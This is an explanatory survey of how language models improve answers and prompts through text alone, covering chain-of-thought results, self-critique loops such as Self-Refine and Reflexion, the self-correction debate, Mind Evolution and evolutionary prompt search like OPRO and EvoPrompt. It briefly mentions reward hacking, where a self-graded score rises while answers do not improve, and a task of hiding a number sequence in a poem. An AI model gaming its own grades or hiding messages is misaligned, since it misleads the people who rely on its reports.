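# How language models evolve and refine reasoning through prompts alone

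## What can change when the model and its code stay fixed

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it reads before it starts to write, called the prompt or, more broadly, the context. Changing the prompt only requires writing new text, whereas changing the weights takes data, hardware and money. In the early 2020s, researchers began having language models write prompts too. A model writes instructions, a program tests them on problems with known answers, and the model writes variations on the best one. The model is called frozen because its weights stay the same in every round, so any improvement has to come from the text.

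### Why a prompt changes the reasoning

A language model estimates a probability distribution over text. From everything in the context so far, the network computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software around it picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. For a prompt $p$, a question $x$ and an output $\hat y$ of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is

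$$P_\theta(\hat y \mid p, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_\theta(\hat y_t \mid p, x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The prompt appears in every factor, and so does everything the model has already written.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the same question with two different endings. The model had to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of the juggler's 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. When the text ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model wrote 8, which is wrong. When it ended with "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that half of the 16 balls are golf balls, which makes 8, and that half of those are blue, which makes 4. The first ending is likely to be followed by a bare number, so the model has to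 do both halvings at once. The second is likely to be followed by working, and once "8 golf balls" is in the context, the model only has to halve 8.

On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the same phrase raised the accuracy of a later GPT-3 variant from 17.7% to 78.7%. But it lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Kojima and colleagues' results also show that the wording of the request for a final answer can skew comparisons between prompts. On StrategyQA, where the reasoning steps are implicit in the question, the baseline without the phrase scored 12.7% with one wording of that request and 54.3% with another.

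By 2025, the instruction "Think step by step" had lost most of its effect. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. Compared with asking for a direct answer, "Think step by step" changed the average performance of models with built-in reasoning by +2.9% (o3-mini), +3.1% (o4-mini) and −3.3% (Gemini Flash 2.5). Many models now write out their steps by default, so the instruction adds little.

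Models are still sensitive to the prompt, though that particular trick has faded. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how this sensitivity shifted from the choice and order of worked examples to features such as output format, turn structure and the available tools. Text unrelated to the task can also matter. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, varied by up to 4% over a week in which the provider's hidden system prompt carried a different date each day. Other things on the provider's servers may also have changed that week, so the experiment on Llama 3.1, a model with downloadable weights, isolates the date's effect better. In that experiment, the date changed the first few tokens of the reasoning, and these small differences grew into different arguments and answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the effect larger,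 contrary to the researchers' expectation.

There is also an exact way to describe what a prompt does inside the network. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further layer, the MLP, transforms the result at each position. Let $z$ be the vector that reaches a weight matrix $W$ in the MLP when the prompt is absent, and $z_C$ the vector that reaches it when the prompt is present. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, add to $W$ the patch

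$$\Delta W = \frac{W (z_C - z)\, z^{\top}}{\lVert z \rVert^2}.$$

Since $z^{\top}z = \lVert z \rVert^2$, the patched matrix without the prompt gives the same result as the original matrix with it, $(W + \Delta W)z = W z_C$. A second adjustment, to a vector that scales the MLP's output, accounts for the part of the signal that bypasses the MLP. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) had already proved the result for a simpler block. Goldwaser and colleagues extended it to all the layers of a modern model. In their tests on Google's Gemma 3, the patched model without the prompt nearly reproduced the original model's token scores with it.

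The theorem describes the size and shape of a prompt's effect, but it isn't evidence that the model carries out this kind of update. The patch is different for every token, and infinitely many other patches would give the same output. The stored weights never change, and the effect disappears when the prompt is removed.

### The prompt as a program

If a text can do the work of a change in weights, it can be seen as the model's program. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wrote in 1990 that the "program of a neural network is its weight matrix". In 1993 he described a network that could modify its own weights, including those that control the modification, and in 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, a problem solver that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Irie and colleagues published a more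 scalable self-modifying weight matrix in 2022. These methods are hard to scale to language models because a network needs additional parameters to adjust all its own, and language models already have a great many. *Promptbreeder* instead treats the prompt as the program. A prompt strongly influences what a language model does, and a language model can write prompts, so it can edit its own program by writing ordinary sentences.

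*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) gives the analogy some theoretical support by proving that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The proof shows that some such transformer exists, not whether a given commercial model has this property or whether anyone could find the right prompt.

The analogy between prompts and programs fails here because a programmer can work out what a program will do from its source code and the rules of the language, but nobody can do this with a prompt. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) therefore concludes that testing must be repeated after every change of prompt or model, and it treats the model and the settings for picking tokens as part of what is being tested. On this view, the same sentence given to two models makes two different programs. Because a prompt's effect has to be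 found by testing, methods that search for better prompts depend heavily on scores.

### The search problem and the loop

Tao, Wu and Wong (2026), in *SePO*, write the problem in a form that fits most of the field:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D}\big[\,S(x, y, A_p(x))\,\big].$$

Here $p$ is a task prompt, the instruction text that accompanies each question, and $\mathcal D$ is a collection of problems, each pairing a question $x$ with its correct answer $y$. The task model is the frozen model that answers the questions, and $A_p(x)$ is its response to $x$ under $p$. The scoring function $S$ compares that response with $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems drawn from $\mathcal D$, and $\arg\max$ selects the prompt with the highest average, $p^{*}$. If $S$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is accuracy. In the juggler problem, $y$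 is 4, so the first wording scores 0 and the second scores 1. Over all of MultiArith, the two wordings average 0.177 and 0.787.

There are too many possible strings of text to try them all, and there is no gradient to follow as there is when training weights. The search therefore runs as a loop. A model called the optimizer, which may be the task model under different instructions, proposes a new text. The task model runs with that text on a batch of problems, and a scoring function turns the results into a number. A selection rule then keeps or discards the text, and the next proposal starts from what has been kept.

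A prompt's score is only an estimate of its accuracy. Promptbreeder scores a prompt on 100 problems at a time, so the score of a prompt whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A candidate that scores two points higher than its parent may well be no better.

A common variant puts a diagnosis between the score and the next proposal. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, write the update as

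$$C_{t+1} = f\big(C_t,\; g(\tau_t, r_t, C_t)\big),$$

where $C_t$ is the text at round $t$, $\tau_t$ is the trace (the record of what the model did on a problem), $r_t$ is the score, $g$ is a reflection that explains in words what went wrong, and $f$ is the edit that follows from it. They compare the reflection to the gradient in ordinary training, the quantity that gives the direction in which each weight should move. The comparison concerns function only, as they stress, since a written diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways that a gradient cannot. The bare formula also contains no step that rejects a bad edit. Vassilyev and colleagues observed one result of learning from single cases: a playbook rewritten after one odd failure swings back and forth without settling.

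### Four texts that can evolve

An answer is the simplest thing to improve. The model drafts a solution, criticizes it and writes a new draft. Tao and colleagues place Self-Refine and Reflexion, two systems from 2023, among the earliest self-improvement methods of this type. The optimization formula does not quite fit this case, since the search is for an answer to one question and the correct $y$ is usually what the user wants to find.

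A task prompt, the $p$ in the formula, is more lasting: it is a single text meant to serve every problem of a given kind. Once someone has found a good one, using it requires only the tokens it occupies.

A playbook is a growing list of lessons from earlier tasks that the model reads before later ones. Because each lesson is a separate entry, one can be changed without altering the others. Vassilyev and colleagues count ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet as playbook systems. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes SkillOpt, which maintains a "skill document" for a frozen agent and accepts an edit only if the score rises on problems set aside for that check. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) excludes from its definition of self-evolving agents any system that stores every interaction without choosing among them.

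Finally, the optimizer follows its own instructions, which are also text. Promptbreeder and SePO evolve these along with the task prompts. One can judge the instructions only indirectly, by checking whether the prompts the optimizer writes with them score better than the ones it started from.

This leaves out two related families of methods, those that change code and those that change weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine and ADAS change agents' code, AlphaEvolve evolves algorithms for scientific and engineering problems, and STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer) rewrites the program that does the improving. Reinforcement learning and other training on a model's own output change the weights, and *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) separates such methods from those that keep the weights frozen. Both families can change things that a prompt cannot, but they lack what Tao and colleagues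 value in a prompt, namely that a person can read it and carry it over to another model.

### Two senses of "without code"

Nearly all published systems in which a model improves itself through prompts rely on a harness, ordinary software written by people that calls the model, feeds it problems, computes the scores, stores the candidates and applies the selection rule. Such work is often described as self-improvement "without code", but this means only that the evolving object is text. Even Kojima and colleagues' one-line trick needed a program that called the model once for the reasoning and again for the final answer, then took the first number in the reply as the answer. Fernando and colleagues note the same limit in Promptbreeder, which evolves the content of the prompts but not the algorithm that applies them.

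A small experiment by Konwinski (2023) shows what happens when there is little software around the model. He wrote a paragraph that contained the current values of a Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and an instruction to output the same paragraph with the values moved on by one step. At first a person pasted each output back in as the next input, and later a few lines of Python did this. In both versions the model rewrites the text at every round, but nothing checks the result. A three-line program that added the numbers would have caught every mistake. In one run the model's sixteenth response contained 2504 instead of 2584. Konwinski noticed that the model sometimes got a number wrong and the next one right, and concluded that it was recalling the sequence from memory, with errors.

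In the stricter sense, "without code" means a bare chat window with no tools, where users paste in self-improvement frameworks as plain text. The model has to propose candidate texts, try them, grade them and choose among them in a single conversation. A candidate marked as discarded stays in the context, and every later token is conditioned on it. A second attempt at a problem is therefore not independent of the first. The grade is also generated text, conditioned on the draft it is supposed to evaluate, and there is no correct answer $y$ to check it against unless the user supplies one.

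## Revising an answer by self-criticism

In the smallest loop, a model criticizes a single answer and then revises it. Whether the revision is better depends mostly on whether the criticism is correct, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often it is.

### Drafts, criticism and lessons

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one frozen model $M$ with three prompts. The first prompt produces a draft $y_0$ for the question $x$. The second asks the same model for feedback on the current draft,

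$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t),$$

and the third asks for a new draft, given all the earlier drafts and feedback:

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, fb_0, \dots, y_t, fb_t).$$

The prompts include examples of the desired feedback, which points to a particular place in the draft and proposes a change. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the feedback was that the loop is slow and that the formula $n(n+1)/2$ would be faster. The process stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the model's feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a high score.

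*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a written lesson after each failed attempt. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If it fails, a third role reads the trace and the score and writes down what to do differently. The actor then starts again from the beginning with that lesson in the prompt. In one household game, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from the desk where the lamp stood, walked to another desk and tried to use the lamp there. Its lesson was to go to the first desk and find the lamp before anything else, and the second attempt succeeded. Reflexion keeps only the last one to three lessons and uses them to retry the same task, whereas playbooks keep lessons for other tasks.

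### One problem, with and without an error signal

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) reproduces GPT-3.5's work on a problem about gift bags. Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Bags cost \$2 each, so she will spend 16 × 0.75 × \$2 = \$24. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent friends, leaving 12, and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave nine bags and \$18.

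Suppose a program has the correct answer, \$24. It compares this with the model's answer of \$18 and reports an error. In the first round of correction, the model reviews its work, calculates that three quarters of 16 is 12 bags, and answers \$24. The program finds a match and ends the loop, so the model gets no second round in which to change its answer again.

The first round can go just as well without the program. In the published transcript, the instruction was only to review the answer and find problems with it, and GPT-3.5 arrived at \$24. It wrongly attributed the error to the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which the problem states, instead of the double subtraction. But without the program, nothing ends the loop. A second round would repeat the instruction to find problems, this time with a correct answer. The model might confirm \$24, or it might write that it forgot the absent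 friends, subtract them again and return to \$18.

GPT-3.5 did replace a correct answer with a wrong one in this way on another problem. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and yogurts are sold at four for \$5. The model correctly calculated a cost of \$2.50 a day and \$75 for 30 days. When asked to find problems in its answer, it multiplied the daily cost by 15, the number of four-yogurt packs, instead of by 30 days, and changed the answer to \$37.50.

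### The results of 2023 and the objection

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. The gains were large where quality is a matter of preference. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first drafts in 74.6% of cases. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On math problems, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. In 94% of the math cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified its wrong answers, GPT-3.5 reached 68.9%.

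Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures from the math and programming tasks by hand. In 33%, the model's feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it suggested the wrong fix. Only 6% came from a poor revision after good feedback. Later rounds of revision helped less than the first. Averaged over three models, the code-optimization score rose from 22.0 to 27.0, then to 27.9 and 28.8. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats this kind of leveling off as typical of self-improvement loops.

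In Reflexion's test of reasoning, GPT-4 answered 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, with the relevant Wikipedia text provided. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 80% over repeated attempts. Between attempts, however, the test software compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only the wrong ones, so accuracy could not fall.

Huang and colleagues objected mainly to using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. They ran the same kind of correction twice on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, once using the correct answers to decide when to stop and once letting the model decide whether to keep its answer.

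| Model and test | First answer | Correct answers decide when to stop | Two rounds without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The stopping rule alone can raise accuracy substantially. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so four remain after a wrong answer, and two different random guesses will include the right one half the time. Random guessing with the same stopping rule would therefore raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached through self-correction, and GPT-4 from 82% to 91%, higher than it reached through self-correction.

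Some drops in the last column are stronger evidence than others. The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions, so its drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions, and GPT-3.5's drop there is small. But GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options are often plausible enough that asking the model to reconsider can push it towards one of them. Instructions that presuppose mistakes don't fully explain the drops. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a neutral instruction to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect, its accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds.

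Huang and colleagues raised two further points about fair comparison. First, self-correction calls the model several times, so it should be compared with methods that use as many calls. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of one model scored 83.0% with nine responses, while self-consistency, a majority vote over independent responses, scored 88.2% with the same number. Second, the first prompt should state the task's requirements clearly. One Self-Refine task asks for text containing 20 to 30 given words, but the original first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear, although the feedback prompt implied it. After Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words at the first attempt, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

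### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before revision, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Afterwards the accuracy is

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,r - a\,s,$$

so revision helps only when $(1-a)\,r$ is larger than $a\,s$.

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and revision repairs 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones, it gains six and loses eight, and accuracy falls to 78%. A weaker model that starts with 50 right answers and revises at the same rates gains 15 and loses five, which brings it to 60%. The higher the starting accuracy, the lower the spoiling rate must be relative to the repair rate for revision to help. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5% on GSM8K, there are about 21 right answers for every wrong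 one, so a wrong answer must be about 21 times as likely to be repaired as a right answer is to be spoiled for revision to break even. A rule that uses the correct answers to decide when to stop revising sets $s$, the share of right answers spoiled, to zero, and the first model then reaches 86% with no improvement in its ability to criticize.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted how often five newer models repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones without outside feedback. On satisfiability problems, which ask for true and false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired its answers to 17.9% of the problems and spoiled none, raising its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it repaired 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%,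 so its accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

### Tests on newer models

Many current models are trained to reason at length before they answer, and they often review their own steps as they reason. This has not settled the dispute, because tests from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including reasoning models, on 1,000 problems in 11 fields from mathematics to law. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. When models had up to five turns to improve their answers without any feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3%, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the models were instead told which checklist items they had failed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. This feedback came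 from the marking scheme, so the near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Still, they show that the models could correct their answers once told what was missing, and that their difficulty was in finding it themselves, as it was for the models of 2023.

Stav and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. Self-correction improved the average score of their five models on every benchmark. The gains were smaller for the strongest models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, perhaps because these already correct themselves while reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one point.

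The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily answers to each sub-task of BIG-Bench Extra Hard can be checked. Self-correction tended to gain more on the sub-tasks rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). RefineBench contains many essays and legal questions, which can't be checked quickly. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench, although it improved its answers on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition problems.

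Self-Refine also helps a small recent model more on math than it helped the models of 2023. Zhou and Cheng (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines*. Self-Refine raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 57.4% to 65.6% on the math part of LiveBench, a benchmark built from recent problems, but only from 53.0% to 54.3% on graduate-level questions across many subjects.

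The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is too strong for today's models, at least on problems where checking is easy. But they are still right that methods should be compared at equal compute. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single first answer and left majority voting to future work, so their gains do not show that criticism is the best use of the extra calls. *SCoRe*, cited in *AhaPro* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. If such training succeeds, it improves the critic by changing the model's weights, which prompt loops do not do.

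### Where the feedback comes from

A criticism helps if it adds information that the draft did not contain. Running a program against a unit test, a small piece of code that checks whether a function returns the expected value, provides such information. If the test expects 10 and the function returns 12, something is wrong, even if the model's explanation of its code is convincing. A model that judges its own reasoning may well repeat the misunderstanding that produced the draft.

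Reflexion's programming results depended heavily on the quality of the tests, which the model wrote itself and an ordinary interpreter ran. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, Reflexion scored 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to faulty tests. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, only 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, but 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. The agent stopped revising once a program passed, so it submitted these programs with their errors.

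They then removed the parts one at a time on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With written reflection but no tests, the result fell to 52%, because the agent could not tell when its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no written reflection, it stayed at 60%. Tests show that a program fails but not why, and it helped to have the model write down the reason before changing the code.

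It is less clear how much a model benefits from learning where its error is. *AhaPro* cites work in which this information improved later corrections, while Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models often fail even when they have it. According to *AhaPro*, this can happen either because the model doesn't come up with a better answer or because it comes up with one but doesn't adopt it.

A second model can serve as the critic, and it is useful to the extent that it can do things the first model cannot. Madaan and colleagues had Vicuna-13B, a small open model, write first answers to math problems and ChatGPT criticize and revise them. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, but ChatGPT scored 74.8% by itself, so it would have been better to give it the problems directly. A critic adds less when it is the same kind of model as the one that wrote the answer. In Huang and colleagues' debate experiment,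 the critics were copies of the model they criticized, and they did worse than a vote.

A model critiques its own answers best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Finding values that satisfy a long logical formula may take a lot of searching, but checking proposed values only requires going through the clauses one by one. Few questions about history or law can be split into such simple checks. If the model's own grade also decides which draft is kept, the grade can rise while the answer gets no better, which is a form of reward hacking.

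### Evolving a population of answers

Self-Refine repeatedly revises a single answer, so a bad early decision can persist through every revision. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) introduce Mind Evolution, a method that keeps many answers to the same problem and combines them to write new ones. They tested it mainly on planning tasks, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

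In one of these tasks, a traveler wants to visit five cities in 16 days by direct flights, attend a show in Madrid from day 3 to day 7, and be in Santorini for a wedding between days 7 and 12. Mind Evolution starts by having the model write several plans independently and revise each a few times. A program scores every plan and lists in words the requirements it breaks, such as a flight that does not exist. Mind Evolution then draws up to five parent plans at random, with better odds for higher scores, and puts them and their evaluations in a prompt. The model responds first as a critic who analyzes what is wrong with the parents, and then as an author who writes one new plan. Genetic algorithms usually produce offspring by splicing pieces of two parents together and then making random changes. Here the model combines and changes the parents in one step by writing new text based on them.

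The harness is also designed to keep the plans from becoming too similar. About one conversation in six starts without any parents. The plans are divided into four separate groups, called islands, and the best five from each island are copied to the next. Every three generations, the harness replaces the plans on the two weakest islands with strong plans that the model picked because they differ from one another. Over ten generations, with five four-turn conversations per island in each generation, the search can produce at most 800 plans.

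Lee, Fischer and colleagues compared this with taking the first answer, generating up to 800 independent answers until one passes (best-of-N), and revising ten answers separately, up to 80 times each. The table shows the share of validation problems solved and, in brackets, the average cost per problem at October 2024 prices.

| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
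| First answer | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Best-of-N | 55.6% (\$0.47) | 77.2% (\$0.10) | 69.4% (\$0.39) |
| Separate revision | 82.8% (\$2.75) | 74.4% (\$3.23) | 62.0% (\$2.53) |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% (\$0.29) | 96.2% (\$0.17) | 85.0% (\$0.52) |

Mind Evolution's lead over best-of-N on TravelPlanner overstates the benefit of evolution. Some of the benchmark's rules, such as the rule that a trip must end in the city where it began, are not in the problem text, so the model can learn them only from the evaluator's comments. Best-of-N uses the evaluator to decide when to stop but never shows the model those comments. Separate revision does show them, so it is the fairer comparison, and Mind Evolution beats it on all three tasks at a fraction of the cost.

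The evaluator's comments also matter a great deal in Mind Evolution. Lee, Fischer and colleagues added its components one by one on TravelPlanner. A version without the critic, the comments or two smaller components solved 46.1% of the problems. Adding the critic raised this to 71.1%, and giving the critic task-specific questions raised it to 76.1%. Adding the comments raised it to 91.1%, and letting the model choose the plans that restart an island added the last few points.

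All of this requires someone to write a program that can test a plan against every requirement. A person can write the rules for a valid trip without knowing any trip that satisfies them, so the program differs from the stored answers that Huang and colleagues objected to. People can also write such programs for some tasks that are hard to state formally. Lee, Fischer and colleagues devised a task in which the model must use code words to hide a sequence of numbers in a poem or story, and a program can check the hidden message. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mind Evolution solved 46.5% of these problems, compared with 19.8% for separate revision. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent program for a legal argument or a medical judgment. A model could score the answers instead, but Lee, Fischer and colleagues left that to later work because such evaluators are noisy and not fully reliable.

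The search also saves only the answer. It took about 170 model calls per problem on TravelPlanner, and it starts each new trip with an empty population, even if the plans for that trip break the same unwritten rules as the plans for the last one.

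## Evolving instructions by variation and selection

A good task prompt, once found, can be reused on new problems, whereas Mind Evolution has to search for a plan again for each one. From late 2022, researchers used evolutionary algorithms, optimization methods decades older than language models, to search for such prompts. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the better ones and discards the worse ones.

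### The algorithm on prompts

The algorithm starts with $N$ prompts, written by people or by a language model, and the harness scores each on a set $\mathcal D$ of development questions. The harness then picks some prompts as parents, has a language model write a new prompt based on them, and scores it. It repeats this until it has $N$ new prompts, then ranks old and new together, keeps the best $N$ and starts the next generation. After $T$ generations, it returns the prompt with the highest score.

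Nearly all the cost lies in the scoring. Each new prompt takes one call to write and $|\mathcal D|$ calls to test, so a run takes about

$$N \cdot T \cdot (1 + |\mathcal D|)$$

calls. For classification tasks, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, used ten prompts, ten generations and 200 questions. That comes to 20,100 calls, of which only 100 write prompts.

### Variation that stays readable

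A classical genetic algorithm splices and changes strings at random. This works for strings of ones and zeros, since the result is always another such string, but it usually breaks sentences. For example, if we cut "Let's think step by step" and "Let's solve the problem together" after the second word, then join the start of the first to the end of the second, we get "Let's think the problem together". Swapping in random words from a dictionary would be worse.

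A language model can vary a sentence without breaking it, because its training consists of predicting how text goes on. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, put a few parents in a prompt, one per line, and let the model continue the list. They gave it no instruction to combine anything. In the notation used earlier for a model's output, the child $x'$ is a sample from

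$$x' \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_k),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the parents. Whatever the parents have in common is likely to appear in the next line too.

Meyerson and colleagues first tested this on strings of six ones and zeros. As they put more parents in the prompt, the share of children that were valid strings approached 100%. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, because with five the model more often copied a parent. The children also resembled their parents, so when all the parents were close to a string of all ones, most of the children were too. Larger models produced more children that were both valid and new.

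The language model was still the weaker operator on this toy problem. When the goal was a string of ten ones, the classical method reached it in all 20 runs and the language model in 16. The language model has an advantage on material that simple edits would ruin, such as sentences, formulas and program code. That advantage also depends on its training data. In a search for mathematical formulas, a model trained on scientific papers did better than a general model of about the same size.

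### Inferring instructions from examples

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which needs no starting prompt. The model reads a few inputs with their correct outputs, such as singular nouns with their plurals, and writes an instruction that would produce those outputs from the inputs. It does this 50 times by default. To save model calls, APE first tests every candidate instruction on a few questions, then tests only the promising ones on more.

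Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT. APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 tasks in a set of short language exercises and on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a larger and harder collection.

"Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers" searched for a better version of "Let's think step by step". It had the model solve problems with that phrase, threw out the solutions with wrong answers, and looked for an opening phrase that made the remaining solutions most probable. The best phrase begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way". It raised accuracy on MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0% and on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%.

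Besides selecting from one large batch, APE has an evolutionary mode, in which the model writes variants of the best candidates and the harness tests them. The candidates improved as a group, but their quality levelled off after about three rounds, and the top instruction tended to stay the same. On six tasks, the extra rounds helped slightly where APE had trailed the human prompts and made little difference elsewhere, so Zhou and colleagues left this mode off by default. Quality may have levelled off partly because the model is asked for variants with a similar meaning, which can improve an instruction's wording but will seldom lead to a different approach.

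### Showing the optimizer its earlier scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, dropped the requirement that new instructions stay close in meaning to old ones. Their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), gives a language model, the optimizer, the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, along with three sample problems that mark where the instruction will go. The prompt asks for an instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The optimizer writes eight per step, and the harness tests them and updates the list. New instructions have no specific parents, because the optimizer sees the whole list and can use whatever the high-scoring instructions have in common. The list runs from worst to best, which worked better than the reverse or a random order. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the text nearest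 the end of the prompt influences the model most.

In OPRO's main experiment, Google's PaLM 2-L answered GSM8K problems, and a version of the same model trained to follow instructions wrote the prompts. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the sample of training problems. By step 4 it had found "Let's break it down!" (71.3%), and by step 6 "Let's do the math!" (78.2%). At step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test problems, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison, another Google model.

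These gains depend on the model. APE's phrase, which had improved InstructGPT's arithmetic, scored 58.8% with PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, 13 points below the phrase it was meant to replace. With text-bison it scored slightly higher than that phrase, 65.6% against 64.4%.

The choice of optimizer also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models proposed better instructions on average, although a small model also produced some good ones when sampled enough times. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) argues that small models are limited in this role. The optimizer has the difficult task of finding a useful pattern in results like those in the paper's sample list, where an empty instruction scores 40 and "The number asked for is" scores 39. But a stronger optimizer doesn't guarantee a better prompt. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write instructions for PaLM 2-L, its best one scored 74.5%, while GPT-3.5's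 best scored 78.5%.

### Crossing two prompts

EvoPrompt stays closer to the classical algorithm. In its genetic version, the harness draws two parents at random, with probabilities in proportion to their scores:

$$P(\text{choose } p_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}.$$

It then asks the optimizer, in a single request, to cross the two prompts over by writing a new prompt that takes something from each, and to mutate the result by changing some of its wording. A worked example of the procedure comes before the request so that the optimizer follows the steps.

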